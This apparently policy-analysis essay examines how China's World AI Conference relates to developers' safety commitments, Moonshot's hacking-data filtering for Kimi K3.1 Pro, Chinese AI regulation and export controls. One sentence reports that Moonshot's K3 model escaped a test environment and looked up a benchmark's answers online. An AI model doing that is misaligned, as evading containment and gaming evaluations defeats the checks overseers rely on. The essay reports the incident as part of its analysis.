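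The Chinese version leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below that level, MLex (2025) reported. The Chinese commitments go further than Seoul on data security and open-source models but set no such limits. A company could find in testing that a model is dangerous, disclose the danger, and still release the model without clearly breaking its commitments. More Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined the Seoul list by February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

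The conference had a more direct part in the next step. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the companies' commitments reappeared there in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. The article counts DeepSeek among the companies missing from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because the new document seems to have been largely a plan for the alliance's future work, and DeepSeek and other large companies had published accounts that same month of how they had carried out the first commitments. If the conference gave them a deadline for those accounts, its effect was real but small, because the alliance could have chosen another date.

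The companies report on themselves, and neither Singer nor AI Frontiers describes an inspector who checks the reports or a penalty for breaking the pledge. After the 2025 conference, AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### What the companies publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot are hard to compare because they disclose different things. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, and added detail on safety after the journal's referees commented. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a model that screens users' requests and other models' answers for harmful content. Z.AI helped write the open-weight risk framework of November 2026. Moonshot described its work on hacking risk when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, though Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1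 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post and not a technical report.

Companies can disclose safety information for ordinary reasons. DeepSeek wanted to publish a paper in *Nature* and had to answer the referees' questions about safety to do so, while no conference speech put comparable pressure on the company.

Some outside testing happens without any promise from the developer. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Testing between those dates is useful because a company can still delay publishing the weights if the results are bad. But neither government could have ordered Moonshot to wait, and no Chinese regulator is known to have asked for the assessment.

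The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, graded eight developers in December 2025. Independent experts marked each company on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.AI and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, while China's Alibaba Cloud received a D−. Moonshot was not graded. The widest gap was between three leading Western laboratories and the other five companies, two of which were American.

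Z.AI and DeepSeek both received an F in the institute's July 2025 edition, and their grades rose to a D after that year's conference. The institute also revised its indicators between editions, so the rise could come from that or from the disclosures the companies made that summer. The new grades predate everything the four companies released in 2026.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, three months after the conference. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the material that teaches general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect, the company tested how well the model and a similar version trained without the cuts could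 find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those for two other open models.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

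The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they lowered its score by less than ten points, and without them the score would have risen by 57 points since K3. General programming skill probably explains most of the remaining gain, because understanding how software works helps a person understand how to break it. The filter also came too late to remove what K3 had already learned. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so Moonshot could only leave hacking material out of the new training.

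Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The table shows that K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model without the cuts, and was slightly worse with them. This limit is relative, so it will rise whenever any company publishes a more dangerous open model. If DeepSeek released one that solved 95 percent of the tasks, Moonshot could drop the filter and still meet this aim. Fixed red lines, such as those in the Shanghai laboratory's framework, would not rise with other companies' releases.

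Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone who has them can run independent hacking tests on the released model, but measuring the filter's effect would require the unfiltered version, which Moonshot did not plan to release. A skilled team could also train some of the missing skills back in.

Moonshot still changed its conduct, since it knowingly gave up some of its model's ability. Chinese regulation is one possible reason. A week before the model's launch, the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI technology that writes malicious code. The draft came too late to have shaped the training, but officials had been discussing export limits with AI companies since June. Press accounts list Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as participants but not Moonshot, which could have learned of the talks from those accounts. A company that expected controls on hacking tools had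 good reason to show restraint before the rules were final.

Foreign pressure was also strong. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August Moonshot's K3 model drew further scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts. Foreign customers are the main source of growth for Chinese developers, and Moonshot could lose many of them, as well as its remaining access to American chips, if someone used a Kimi model to carry out a serious attack.

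Moonshot also gave up little of commercial value through this restraint. K3.1 Pro lost some skill at breaking into computers, which few legitimate customers pay for, but kept the programming skill that most of them want. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on programming work, it scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2.

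The argument that the conference influenced Moonshot rests on timing. In July the Chair's Statement had called for "necessary guardrails" from leading companies, and participants at a workshop in Shanghai had discussed how to release open models safely. Either may have had some effect. But Moonshot's explanation, as AsiaOne quotes it, refers to the frontier of hacking ability and not to any commitment made in Shanghai. The other pressures on the company would have existed without the conference. Foreign scrutiny and the prospect of Chinese controls are the likelier causes, and the low commercial cost made it easy to respond to them.

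### Safety as compliance, and the argument about chips

Moonshot's decision looks unusual given Graylin and colleagues' finding that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance. A laboratory with this attitude will run the tests that officials require and few others.

The developers who blamed American chip controls for limited testing told Graylin that Washington would let them have more computing power if it really prioritized safety. Testing AI agents does take a lot of computing power, because an agent may need hours for a single task and evaluators have to repeat each task to get a reliable score. The shortage also leaves engineers less time to look for a model's flaws, because some spend weeks adapting the model to Huawei's chips.

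Supporters of the chip controls reply that the policy is meant to cause the shortage and the extra work. They cite projections presented in Congress that China will not make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 chip until 2028, which suggests that the controls are delaying China. This defends the controls in general but doesn't directly answer the point about testing. Supporters could add that if Chinese companies reach dangerous capabilities later, evaluators everywhere will have longer to prepare. K3.1 Pro's programming score weakens that argument, because the delay now seems short.

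The compliance finding suggests that a company that sees safety as a matter of satisfying officials would probably use additional chips to train a larger model or serve more customers, unless officials required more testing. Scarce computing power makes safety work harder, but a developer that wants to do it can evidently still do some, as Moonshot did when it trained a second version of K3.1 Pro for comparison. Graylin thinks that the controls do hamper Chinese laboratories, and that tightening them further would achieve less and less while damaging trust between the two governments.

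### Chinese rules since July 2025

If developers comply with China's binding rules, those rules matter more than any voluntary pledge. China has required safety assessments of public generative AI services since August 2023, a year before the conference issued its first governance text. A national standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass easily.

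The standard predates the 2025 conference, although it took effect on 1 November 2025, three months after Li Qiang announced the Action Plan. Regulators published it in April 2025, and most of its content comes from a technical document of February 2024.

It is harder to tell whether the conference influenced China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance for developers and regulators, not a binding rule. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, seven weeks after that year's conference, and gave much more attention to loss of control than the first version had a year earlier. The conference may have helped to make the subject respectable, since Geoffrey Hinton had just discussed AI risk with senior officials in Shanghai. However, the standards committee that issued the framework works on such documents all year, and version 2.0 appears to have been a scheduled update, published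 like the first during the national cybersecurity week. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use and those that follow from its use. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks at the conference ten months later, apparently borrowing the regulators' vocabulary.

A month after the framework, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, include a new article under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The wider revision had been under way since 2022, but the AI article was added late. The article gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules but does not require developers to run any particular test.

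The Communist Party's meetings explain these changes better than the conference does. AI Frontiers notes that the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system" in a July 2024 decision. Officials had begun drafting the decision the previous year. At the Politburo study session of April 2025, Xi asked for faster work on AI laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His speech at the 2026 conference repeated that list almost item by item. Chinese officials take instructions from party decisions, so they would have received these ones without a conference.

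Specialists writing in DigiChina after the speech expected it to have consequences. Kendra Schaefer predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu was more reserved, noting that China still focused mostly on regulating applications and imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Lu also noted that Xi had given safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. It will therefore be hard to attribute any new rule to the Shanghai speech, even if the rule follows it closely.

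### Limits on exporting models

The most important regulatory change of 2026 concerns which AI technology can leave China. The Commerce Ministry has led private talks about this with AI companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also considered making stealing or leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

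These talks began before the 2026 Shanghai conference, and two developments unrelated to it help explain them. On 12 June the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which gave Beijing a precedent and a grievance. Chinese models had also become more dangerous. RANE rated Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as almost equal to Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. On 8 July, nine days before Xi spoke, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that the rapid progress of such models might soon bring a change in regulation.

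Xi then urged countries to encourage open source, and some observers concluded that Beijing had decided against restrictions. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. The phrase about open source goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, and Xi's next point in the speech was about security and control. Webster doubted that officials would close the models for fear of dissidents, who would need costly hardware to run a leading model and would still have to reach the public through closely monitored platforms. Hacking was a more plausible reason for restrictions. In July the British and American institutes had rated the leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking, a harder test than finding flaws. That may be why Beijing had tolerated their release.

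That reassurance no longer held by October, when two Chinese open models could solve more than 80 percent of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's test, compared with 33 percent for K3 in July. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft was open for public comment, but the ministries also announced a temporary requirement to register the relevant exports in advance.

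The draft is much less restrictive of open models than the June options suggested. Xinhua quoted the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson as promising automatic licences for open-source releases. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, because the model would stay in China, but installing it on their own computers abroad would count as an export.

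The October draft helps explain a discrepancy from July. Laboratory leaders had told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, while the press was reporting plans for restrictions. Graylin could not tell whether the companies were uninformed, the government was divided, or the plan was narrower than it sounded. The draft supports the third explanation, as well as Webster's view that hacking would worry Beijing more than dissent. Rebecca Arcesati had wondered in DigiChina whether the discussion came from fear of uncontrollable AI or from a wish to keep valuable know-how at home. The draft has elements of both, since it covers malicious code as well as chip design and solar cells.

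The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, shared technology or joint rule-making. This promise does depend on the conference. A Chinese ministry is proposing to treat some countries differently because of an organisation that Li Qiang first proposed there. The promise came after his proposal and could hardly have taken this form without WAICO. China might otherwise have favoured its partners in the Belt and Road or BRICS, so it is less certain which countries would have benefited without WAICO.

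Offering easier export terms to WAICO members is diplomatically useful but does little for safety. The members include Iran, Russia and Sudan, and the spokesperson mentioned no requirement that they be able to protect the technology from theft or misuse. If the ministry mainly wanted to keep dangerous tools out of the wrong hands, a government's security practices would be a better test than whether it had signed a treaty. In early December 2026, the promise was less than two months old, and the ministry had not explained which exports would qualify.

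### Developers outside China

The conference is even harder to connect with the conduct of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other foreign developer. Neither Graylin and colleagues nor the specialists in DigiChina describe a foreign company making a safety commitment at the 2026 conference. The governance documents gave companies nothing to sign, whereas the Seoul summit produced a public list of signatories.

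The American laboratories' main safety policies also predate the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, so they could not have drawn on it. Anthropic published its first policy linking stronger safeguards to more capable models in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Later revisions could in principle include ideas from the conference, but the easiest borrowing to document is Chinese borrowing from abroad. The Chinese companies' pledge follows the Seoul text, the 45-degree paper builds on Anthropic's policy, and the Shanghai laboratory used the British institute's Inspect software for its 2025 risk evaluations.

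Webster notes that cheap, open releases of Chinese models challenge the high prices of the leading American companies. But a company that cut its prices after Moonshot released Kimi K3 would be responding to Moonshot rather than to the World AI Conference, where Moonshot had a booth.

Chinese regulation influences foreign companies more than the conference does, at least inside China. Graylin heard that Apple was using Alibaba's Qwen models in its AI features, and earlier press reports partly support this for products sold in China. Apple needs a model that Chinese regulators will approve, whether or not it attended the July conference in Shanghai.
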